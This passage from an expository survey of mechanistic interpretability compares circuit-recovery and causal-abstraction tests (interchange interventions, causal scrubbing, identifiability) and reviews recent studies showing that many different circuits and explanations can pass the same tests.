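The groups are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of a network that adds in a different order depending on the size of the first number, and finding a rule like that would be a real discovery. But their procedure sorts inputs by which swaps succeeded, then scores the groups on the same swaps, and it produces no rule for assigning a new input to a group before testing it. The score also covers only swaps within a group, not those where the base comes from one group and the source from another. A combined model would be much more persuasive if someone could state what the inputs in each group have in common and then predict the outcome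 for inputs not used in the sorting.

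## What each kind of claim implies about the other

If ablation and circuit tests are cases of causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues argue, then a claim about a component is also a claim that some high-level model abstracts the network, though that model is too small to contain an algorithm.

### Component claims as three-variable models

Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of the network. The effects here come from changing the input, whereas McGrath and colleagues defined the effects of changing a component. Call the input $X$, the activations of the chosen part $Z$ and the output $Y$, and compare two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The total effect is the change in $Y$ when the input goes from $x$ to $x'$. The indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when the input stays at $x$ but $Z$ takes the value it would have on $x'$. If the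 two effects are equal for every pair of inputs, $Z$ is a complete mediator. Geiger and colleagues show that $Z$ is a complete mediator exactly when the chain $X \to Z \to Y$, with no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, is a correct high-level model.

We can learn almost nothing from such a chain even if it is correct. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream after layer 6, taken at every position, completely mediates the input's effect on the output for every task, because later layers have no other access to the input. The same chain fits any transformer. The values of its middle variable are whole activation vectors, and the chain does not specify what they represent.

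In the three-variable model for ablation, $X$ and $Z$ both point to $Y$, and $Z$ is the on-off switch. Suppose a researcher ablates some heads to erase the concept of a repeated name and expects a certain degraded behaviour $A$, such as always answering with the first name in the sentence. With $N(x)$ for the network's ordinary output, the rule for $Y$ is

$$Y = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ is an input that needs the concept} \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

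For a recovery claim, $A$ is instead the behaviour that should survive, such as answering with the indirect object.

This model has few variables, but it isn't a simple description of the network, because $N$ is the entire network, left unexplained. The switch also represents the concept poorly. A variable for the repeated name would have as many values as there are names, so one could set it to "Mary" and predict the answer. The switch has only two values, "ablated" and "not ablated", which is why ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Ablation can show even that only if, as the rule requires, the output stays normal on inputs that don't need the concept. An ablation that damages everything is not evidence about repeated names in particular.

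### Matching outputs and matching steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the two kinds of claim as having different aims. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations. The argument assumes that a trained network already contains an idealised explanation of its behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. If so, an explanation that gets every output right can still be wrong, because it may use a different algorithm from the network's.

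These two positions can be reconciled. Geiger and colleagues show that both are claims that matched interventions give matched results. A claim about steps contains more than a claim about outputs alone. A model with only a switch between input and output has no steps to compare with the network's, so it would explain almost nothing even if it were exactly true.

Exact causal abstraction is still stricter than explanatory faithfulness, because it requires intermediate values to match after interventions as well. The definition of explanatory faithfulness compares activations only in ordinary runs, so an explanation with the right intermediate values but the wrong causal links between them could satisfy it. The paper that defines explanatory faithfulness does require causal explanations in its wider definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the matching test alone doesn't check for them.

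### A complete circuit with the wrong label

A tiny network shows that perfect recovery does not imply a correct algorithm. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first neuron detects that at least one input is 1, and its second detects that both are. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. A third neuron has no effect on the output.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
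|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two neurons form a circuit that recovers the behaviour perfectly and is complete and minimal by the criteria of Wang and colleagues. Suppose a researcher labels the first neuron "only the first input is 1" and the second "only the second input is 1", and says the output is 1 if either condition holds. This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, and the circuit's scores stay perfect.

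An interchange intervention shows the mistake. With (0, 0) as the base, we swap in the source's value for the variable "only the first input is 1". The algorithm predicts an output of 1 if the source is (1, 0) and 0 if it is (0, 1). But each neuron has the same value on both sources, so the network must give the same output for both, and one of the predictions must be wrong. Choosing different neurons or rotating the activations cannot help, because the two neurons hold no information about which input was 1.

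Researchers can mislabel components even when they have the right circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 correct circuits from small transformers, with 163 components whose roles follow from known programs. The agents could inspect activations and run their own interventions. The best of four models chose the right tag out of five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common tag. Written descriptions of the components' roles scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The model with that score correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits, so it often described what a circuit did better than what its components did.

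Khan and colleagues trace many failures to incomplete test plans and code that didn't run, so these scores partly measure the agents' skill. A better agent might recover more from the same circuits, but it would still have to run further experiments, since circuits don't come with labels.

Ablating the rest of the network also alters the inputs to the circuit's components, so they may compute something that they don't compute in the intact network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four discovery methods had found on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on the usual faithfulness measure performed worse on new prompts.

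Those percentages overstate the effect of context distortion. The faithfulness score compared whole output distributions, while performance on new prompts mostly measured agreement with the network's answer, so the two can rank circuits differently even without context distortion. Both measures also used ablation. Two other results are more direct evidence of distortion. When Geng and colleagues compared edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit, the worse version scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In a separate experiment, they selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact network's signals, which reversed 96 of them.

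### A correct variable with an unexplained route

The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each between 1 and 10. One component, $s$, outputs $x + y$. Another, $g$, is a backup that outputs $x + y$ when $s$ outputs 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The network's answer is $s + g + z$.

A natural high-level model stores the sum of the first two numbers in one intermediate variable and adds it to the third. Aligning this variable with $s$ gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. For example, with 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 5 as the source, the swap sets $s$ to 12, the backup stays at 0 and the output is 20, as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, because $s$ always receives a value between 2 and 20.

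Setting $s$ to zero instead makes the backup output 6, so the answer stays at 14. Zero ablation therefore shows no effect from $s$, although $s$ supplies the partial sum in every ordinary run. Both results are correct, but they concern different interventions. The high-level model doesn't include the backup, and swaps can't reveal it because they never trigger it.

A correct high-level model implies some component effects. In this example, it implies that this swap raises the answer from 14 to 20, which is more specific than the claim that $s$ matters. But it implies nothing about the effect of replacing $s$ with zero, noise or any other value that no input produces.

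A correct high-level model doesn't imply a recovery claim either. The alignment may leave out the components that compute $x + y$ and those that carry $z$ to the output. These components keep working during the test, but if we ablate everything except $s$, the network can no longer add. Similarly, a variable aligned with part of the residual stream may have an IIA of 100% even if nobody knows which heads write it or read it.

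Component effects can refute a high-level model. Suppose one of the model's variables has the same value on two inputs, but swapping the activations aligned with it between those inputs changes the network's answer. Those activations must then carry information that the variable doesn't capture.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this kind of refutation into a systematic test. It starts from a high-level model and a map that assigns parts of the network to its variables. If the high-level model links two variables, the connection between the corresponding parts counts as relevant. All other connections count as irrelevant. Geiger and colleagues describe the algorithm as a recursion:

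1. Begin at the output with an ordinary input, $b$.
2. For each irrelevant connection into the current node, draw an input at random and use it to compute what the connection carries.
3. For the relevant connections, draw an input on which the current node's high-level variable has the same value as on $b$, and compute what they carry from that.
4. Go to each node that feeds the current one and repeat, with the newly drawn input in place of $b$, until reaching the network's own inputs.
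5. Average the results over many choices of $b$ and compare them with the network's normal performance.

Suppose the hypothesis for the sentence about Mary and John is that the S-Inhibition Heads carry only the repeated name. Scrubbing can then replace their output with its value on any sentence where John repeats, including one with the two names in the opposite order. But these heads also carry the position of the first "John". If both orders are equally common, the position signal averages out. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the logit difference would then fall from about 3.30 to 0.99, so the hypothesis would fail.

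Scrubbing also detects the wrong label in the two-input network. The condition "only the second input is 1" is false on both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so when the network runs on (1, 0), scrubbing may recompute the second neuron on (1, 1). The neuron then outputs 1 instead of 0, and the network gives the wrong answer.

Causal scrubbing is unusually strict in that it treats the graph as a tree in which each path has its own copy of every node, which its users call treeification. Suppose A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D. There are then three paths from A to D: through B alone, through C alone, and through B and then C. If we patch B and C in the ordinary graph, D can depend on at most two inputs, whereas in the tree it can depend on three. A hypothesis can thus assign B one role on its direct path to D and another on its path through C. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise gave every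 path its own copy of the input. The computation treeification requires can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Even so, scrubbing is only a borderline test of high-level models, because it uses the high-level model only to choose which inputs to resample and never intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues therefore reduce it to the same three variables as a circuit test, with a switch that records whether scrubbing took place. The result is a recovery score for a form of ablation that depends on the labels.

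Scrubbing can therefore detect a label that leaves out information the network uses, but not one that keeps too much. In the extreme case, every high-level variable stores the complete input and the last step computes the answer. No other input then gives a variable the same value as $b$, so scrubbing replaces nothing and the hypothesis passes for any network. Adding swaps that do change the high-level values would make the method much more like the test behind IIA.

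The weakness matters less for specific hypotheses. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs whose structure they knew. The method identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong the false ones were, though the paper also reports limitations.

### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Researchers can also test a high-level model one step at a time. They learn a translation from activations to the values of each variable, then check whether applying the high-level rule to a step's translated inputs gives its translated output. A model that passes is called a locally consistent abstraction. Unlike exact abstraction, IIA and causal scrubbing, this test doesn't follow the effects of an intervention all the way downstream.

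Each of these tests lets through some hypotheses that another would reject:

| Hypothesis | Exact abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains invented steps that never affect the output | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Keeps the whole input until the last step | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Includes only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Fails | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

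It is debatable whether the hypothesis in the last row should fail. One copy is enough to account for every output on ordinary inputs, so someone who only wants to explain normal behaviour may not need the second, but anyone who wants to predict the effect of damage does.

The first row matters most for published results, because they usually report IIA. A high-level model can contain any number of variables that the network lacks and still score 100%, as long as those variables don't affect the answer.

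Invented variables can even look as if they affect the answer. Suppose a network has five identical neurons that each detect whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the network's answer is their majority vote. An invented model has two variables for "at least 5", two for "at most 10" and one for "between 5 and 10", and its answer is True if at least four of the five are true. Swapping one variable at a time never changes the answer of either the network or the model, so IIA is 100% for every variable.

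Swapping two variables at once reveals the difference. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping both "at least 5" variables leaves the high-level model with three true variables, and it answers False. The network still has three neurons voting True, so it answers True. Early versions of the test swapped only one variable at a time. Later versions swap several, which catches this example but not steps that are completely idle. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* proved that an IIA of 100% guarantees a valid abstraction when the high-level model has a single intermediate variable. The guarantee doesn't extend to models with several.

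Computing IIA never requires examining the high-level model's variables or rules, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses this to find an aligned subspace without any high-level algorithm. The researcher instead supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. In one example, a multiple-choice question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the swapped activations hold the position of the correct option, the answer to the first question should change from C to A.

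This method performed about as well as supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. Much of a high-level algorithm can therefore be absent without lowering the score. A high IIA in such a task is good evidence that some activations hold the position of the right option, but weak evidence about how the network found that position.

The tests can also give different measures of how wrong a hypothesis is. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model does the same with 32-bit numbers. Each step of the high-level model is almost perfect, so the local error is tiny. But rounding errors grow until the two simulations' final positions are unrelated, and both IIA and causal scrubbing score the model as completely wrong. In this case, local error is the better measure for someone who wants to know how the network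 computes.

### Two inputs that always agree

Even exact abstraction can identify the wrong cause if the inputs don't vary enough. For example, a network might have two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are always equal in the available data. An intermediate variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output.

We can align the network with a high-level chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before, by matching $Y_1$ to $X_2$, $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to the output. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), all three values match, and they still match if we set $Y_2$ and $X_3$ both to 0 or both to 1. The chain is therefore a valid abstraction on these inputs, even though it traces the output to an input that has no effect on it. On (1, 0), the chain would predict 0, but the network outputs 1.

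One reply is that the high-level model should include the condition under which it holds, $X_1 = X_2$. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so it would be unreasonable to require an explanation to hold for every input. Adding the condition makes every prediction correct, but it doesn't make $X_2$ the cause, and a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify the cause.

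Another reply is that the problem affects all causal models. For any network and any set of tested inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one, so no set of tests can guarantee that an abstraction generalises. This is true, but the puzzle also concerns the tested inputs, where the chain already has the wrong cause.

For a real network, breaking the correlation is often a simple remedy. If we start from (1, 1) and set only $X_2$ to 0, the chain predicts that the output will change, but it doesn't. Similarly, in the sentences about Mary and John, the unrepeated name is always also the rarer one. Texts in which one name occurs twice and the other three times would separate the two descriptions. In practice, it is hard to notice which properties always occur together, and a researcher who hasn't thought of "the rarer name" as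 an alternative description has no reason to write those texts.

### Both claims on the same tasks

With MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, researchers can compare the two kinds of evidence on real models. Its circuit and variable tracks share four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The variable track also includes a fifth task, on facts about cities.

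For circuits, MIB plots faithfulness at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task strongly. The other is the area between the curve and a perfect match with the full model, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. MIB scores variables by IIA. The table gives results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports both tracks on private test data. The circuits come from EAP-IG and the variables from distributed alignment search (DAS). The IIA figures are for the best layer.

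| Task and model | Circuit's distance from full model | Variable | IIA with DAS | IIA when swapping the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.00 | The carry in addition | 65% | 45% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.14 | Position of the right option | 91% | 68% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.14 | Letter of the right option | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 0.06 | Position of the right option | 93% | 77% |

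The arithmetic row is the clearest real example of a gap between recovering a model's behavior and identifying its algorithm. The circuits match the full model's preference for the right answer almost exactly, but swapping the proposed carry variable gives the predicted answer only about two thirds of the time. The circuit score alone would give no reason to doubt that the model carries. The comparison is rough because the circuit score averages over addition and subtraction, while the variable score covers only addition.

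Distributed alignment search (DAS) gets a perfect score for the option letter, but swapping the whole vector does equally well at the best layer, so the result shows only that the answer is present in the vector at that layer. DAS adds more when it is used to find the position, where it beats swapping the whole vector by 16 to 23 points.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn which edges to keep produced the best circuits across the benchmark. DAS was best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into a large set of rarely active features, did no better than ordinary neurons.

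The 2025 competition improved the scores on both tracks, but the results depended heavily on the measure. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, one new edge-selection method beat EAP-IG by 1.22 to 1.05 on the score for strong performance, but did much worse on distance from the full model, at 0.45 against 0.14. The organisers suggest that distance may be the better measure when the aim is to explain a model's full algorithm. Distance penalises circuits that exaggerate a behaviour, but a circuit at distance 0 could still have the wrong labels, as the two-input network did.

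On the variable track, DAS averaged 75% IIA for a city's continent in Llama 3.1, and two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS averaged 83% and 84%. Only one of the two was tested on the carry, where it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. The organisers warn that a sufficiently flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

Work in 2026 has mostly reduced the supervision that the variable track needs. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into regions and describe the main directions of variation within each, all without labels. Their method beat a strong supervised baseline that learns a mask over neurons on five of eight tasks, and was often competitive with DAS. Muratore and Mathis achieved similar performance without a prepared set of paired prompts. On the circuit track, *Language Model Circuits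 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new attribution method on Llama 3.1 and points out that MIB's circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, which are much coarser units than neurons.

The carry remains difficult to find in language models, though searches for it can succeed in other networks. *PLOT* (2026) looked for three carry variables in a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, using test inputs modelled on MIB's. The average IIA ranged from 0.767 to 0.936, depending on the version of the method. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers could read the carry from the activations of two language models, but swapping it with a version of DAS produced the predicted answer in only one of 64 cases for one model and eight of 64 for the other. The paper leaves open whether the models don't use such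 a variable or the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

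## Why several circuits and several algorithms can pass the same tests

The result of a successful search for a circuit or algorithm is still ambiguous, because a different circuit or algorithm might have passed the same test.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would settle its value. If we observe only the sum of two numbers, for example, no amount of data will reveal either one. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of networks. For a given behaviour and a given set of standards, the explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets those standards.

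A description of attention heads and a description of a three-step procedure can both be right, because they simplify the network at different levels. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal version. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish.) An interpretability task consists of a distribution $\mu$ over causal questions about the network $\mathcal{N}$, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. An explanation $e$ has the loss

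$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathcal{N}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $q(\mathcal{N})$ is the true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ implies. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest loss, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case: if the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ counts wrong outputs, IIA equals $1 - L_\mu$.

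Under this definition, identifiability depends on both the task and the network, so asking different questions can create or remove a tie. Collecting more data for the same questions only lets us measure the tie more precisely.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

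They first tested the approach of finding circuits before interpreting them. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for locally consistent ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked algorithm-first, testing two candidate formulas for XOR. Both formulas had alignments with an IIA of 100%, for a total of 159 even after the researchers excluded any alignment contained in another.

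A second network of the same size shows where the extra interpretations come from. In one of its circuits, a first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. If the researcher sets the cut-off at −0.003, the neuron is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. If the cut-off is 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. The neuron's activation has at least three levels but a gate has only two values, so the researcher has to merge some levels. The later neurons can be interpreted as gates that fit either choice.

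Some of the multiplicity is less serious than the counts suggest. In the second network, 4 of 56 possible formulas had perfect alignments. Two of them were

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

These use the same neurons and differ only in which values they call 0 and 1. The other two formulas compute XOR in the same way and then add a redundant step. The difference in location is more substantial, because either of two neurons could hold $A \vee B$. The circuit count may also include smaller circuits with unneeded parts added, since the search didn't require minimal circuits. The formula for IIA only covers swaps of one variable at a time, so testing joint swaps might have eliminated some of the 159 alignments.

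The bigger networks would still have many explanations even if we discounted a large share of them. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits.

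Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not clearly change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected the drop, since a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for each one. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks at once. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

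### An output with two sufficient causes

*Dead Salmons* works through a case simple enough for a proof. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $0 < p < 1$. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output is $Y = A \vee B$, so it always equals $X$. The four possible circuits are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both, and neither. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

Recovery doesn't distinguish the first three circuits, because each of them always outputs $X$, like the chains that feed an OR gate in Wang and colleagues' toy example. Only the empty circuit is ever wrong. It always outputs 0, which is incorrect with probability $p$.

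Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only complete description of the network, and leaves $A$ alone tied with $B$ alone. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged but turns one circuit into the other, so only a rule that favours one of the two names can break the tie.

Intervening on single components does distinguish the circuits. The table gives the output under each intervention. Setting a component outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit, because the component stays ablated.

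| | No intervention | $A$ set to 1 | $A$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| $A$ alone | $X$ | 1 | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| $B$ alone | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every column. The circuit with $A$ alone, for example, predicts that setting $B$ to 1 does nothing, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. If this question has weight $w$ in $\mu$, the circuit's loss is at least $w(1-p)$, which is above zero. The columns that set a component to 0 resemble Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

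As long as some explanation matches every test result exactly, adding tests can only shrink the set of tied explanations. It is hard to know which tests to add. Here we knew where both copies were, but in a large network a second route may be active only in some contexts, and nobody can list in advance the interventions that would expose it.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Language models are too large for exhaustive search, so researchers look for multiple circuits by running a discovery method many times. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the words. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often words occur in the models'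 training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised, since those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, and two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index). But repeated runs within a band differed by much more than that. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs.

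To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. If those edges did something only that band needs, they should raise accuracy little on other bands' prompts. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band's own prompts and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands' prompts was 81–97% of the gain on the band's own. Both gains are about as large as the accuracy gap between the core and a full circuit, so this is nearly the same as testing whether full circuits work on other bands' prompts.

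The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy on their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. The discovery runs therefore overlap on many of the edges that matter, but no single run is enough to identify which of its edges are shared.

The method can also detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

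Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But these swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already hold the answer. Pairs of circuits also agreed on which prompts they got right in 78–93% of cases, but this agreement could be mostly chance. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time. Circuits in these models had average accuracies in that 88–96% range.

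In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain this asymmetry. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, though circuits still transferred well.

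### Scoring edges or whole components

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the discovery method selected. More lenient scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the core common to all five conditions, accuracy under lenient scoring was 22 points higher than under edge-level scoring in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. A core that fails under edge-level scoring can therefore look almost complete under lenient scoring.

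Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, which is right for a claim about connections. If the claim is only that certain heads are enough, keeping all their outgoing edges is a fair test, but the result then doesn't support a diagram of arrows between the heads.

### Circuits that are not interchangeable

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied the analysis: the discovery method's objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted sentences, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt templates and the random sample. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%.

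Mahale summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and the layers where most of it lies, the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. When size was held fixed and left out of the statements, 27% of pairs still differed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The two most common statements placed the behaviour in early layers and in late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but a mechanism that starts in early layers and finishes in late ones could produce both if different settings capture different parts of it.

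The circuits also failed on different sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

Much of the pool could not have been interchangeable, because many circuits barely did the task. A third of them had only ten edges, and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, about the same as guessing between two names. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy averaged up to 95%, so circuits that mostly worked still made nearly unrelated errors. That fits the agreement figures from the Pythia study, once we allow for chance. The circuits may still use the same algorithm, since it could make different errors when different parts of the network are left out.

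Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits by learning which edges to keep and penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. In GPT-2 small they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name in every IOI sentence when everything else was set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Over 20 runs, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. When the runs used different random starts and no penalty, only 20 edges did.

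They attribute this to the number of possible circuits. If a model's preference for a name is roughly a sum of contributions from edges, many sets of edges will have nearly the same sum, and all of them will give the same answer when the preference doesn't have to be exact. Their proof depends on this approximate linearity.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the different circuits all support the task in normal operation, but their results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the rest contained all but 96 edges of the second circuit. The second circuit succeeds when everything else is set to zero, but evidently doesn't take over when the first is missing. In the network with two copies of $X$, by contrast, removing one copy leaves the other working.

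Their smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the logit of the names it attends to. In this circuit, nothing reaches the inputs that control the head's attention, so it should attend equally to every position and lower the logit of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary". If so, the circuit does the task by favoring the name that appears less often, not by the network's main method, which relies heavily on the position signal.

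Removing any one of the three edges from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Removing edges one at a time would not reveal this drop. Chen and colleagues also found good circuits without any of the three edges, but only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Within each order, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone.

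The three studies asked different questions of their circuits:

| Study | What varied | What a circuit had to do | Overlap | Evidence on function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | The words in the prompts | Stay close to the model's full output, at a threshold chosen for each model | Average of 37–79% | Circuits work well on other words |
| Mahale | The settings of the analysis | Pass a threshold on one of four metrics | Median of 4% | Errors are nearly unrelated |
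| Chen and colleagues | Which edges earlier circuits had used | Choose the right answer with everything else at zero | 4% for the IOI pair | Both circuits have high accuracy |

Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings, so their circuits were likely to resemble each other. Mahale changed the type of ablation, which, as Miller and colleagues argued, partly changes which circuit one is looking for. Chen and colleagues directly rewarded differences between circuits. Their study shows that very different circuits exist, while the other two are better evidence of how much circuits vary in ordinary research.

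### One interpretation with many circuits

Different circuits can implement the same algorithm, just as two programs can sort a list in the same way with different code. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva therefore compare whole families of implementations instead of single circuits.

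Their method can test whether two networks use the same algorithm without naming it. It has four steps:

1. Take the first network and change components outside its circuit. This should produce a variant with the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the first network's activations into the variant's, and vice versa.
3. Do the same for the first network and the second network.
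4. Repeat this many times, in both directions. If the second network is about as close as the variants, the score is near 1. If it is always further away, the score is near 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method thus recognised the same algorithm across many architectures and sets of weights.

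On the IOI task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores are weaker evidence than the permutation test, because models from one family also have similar training and architecture, which could make their activations alike whatever algorithm they use. The method also assumes that researchers have found the circuit correctly, since it treats changes outside the circuit as harmless.

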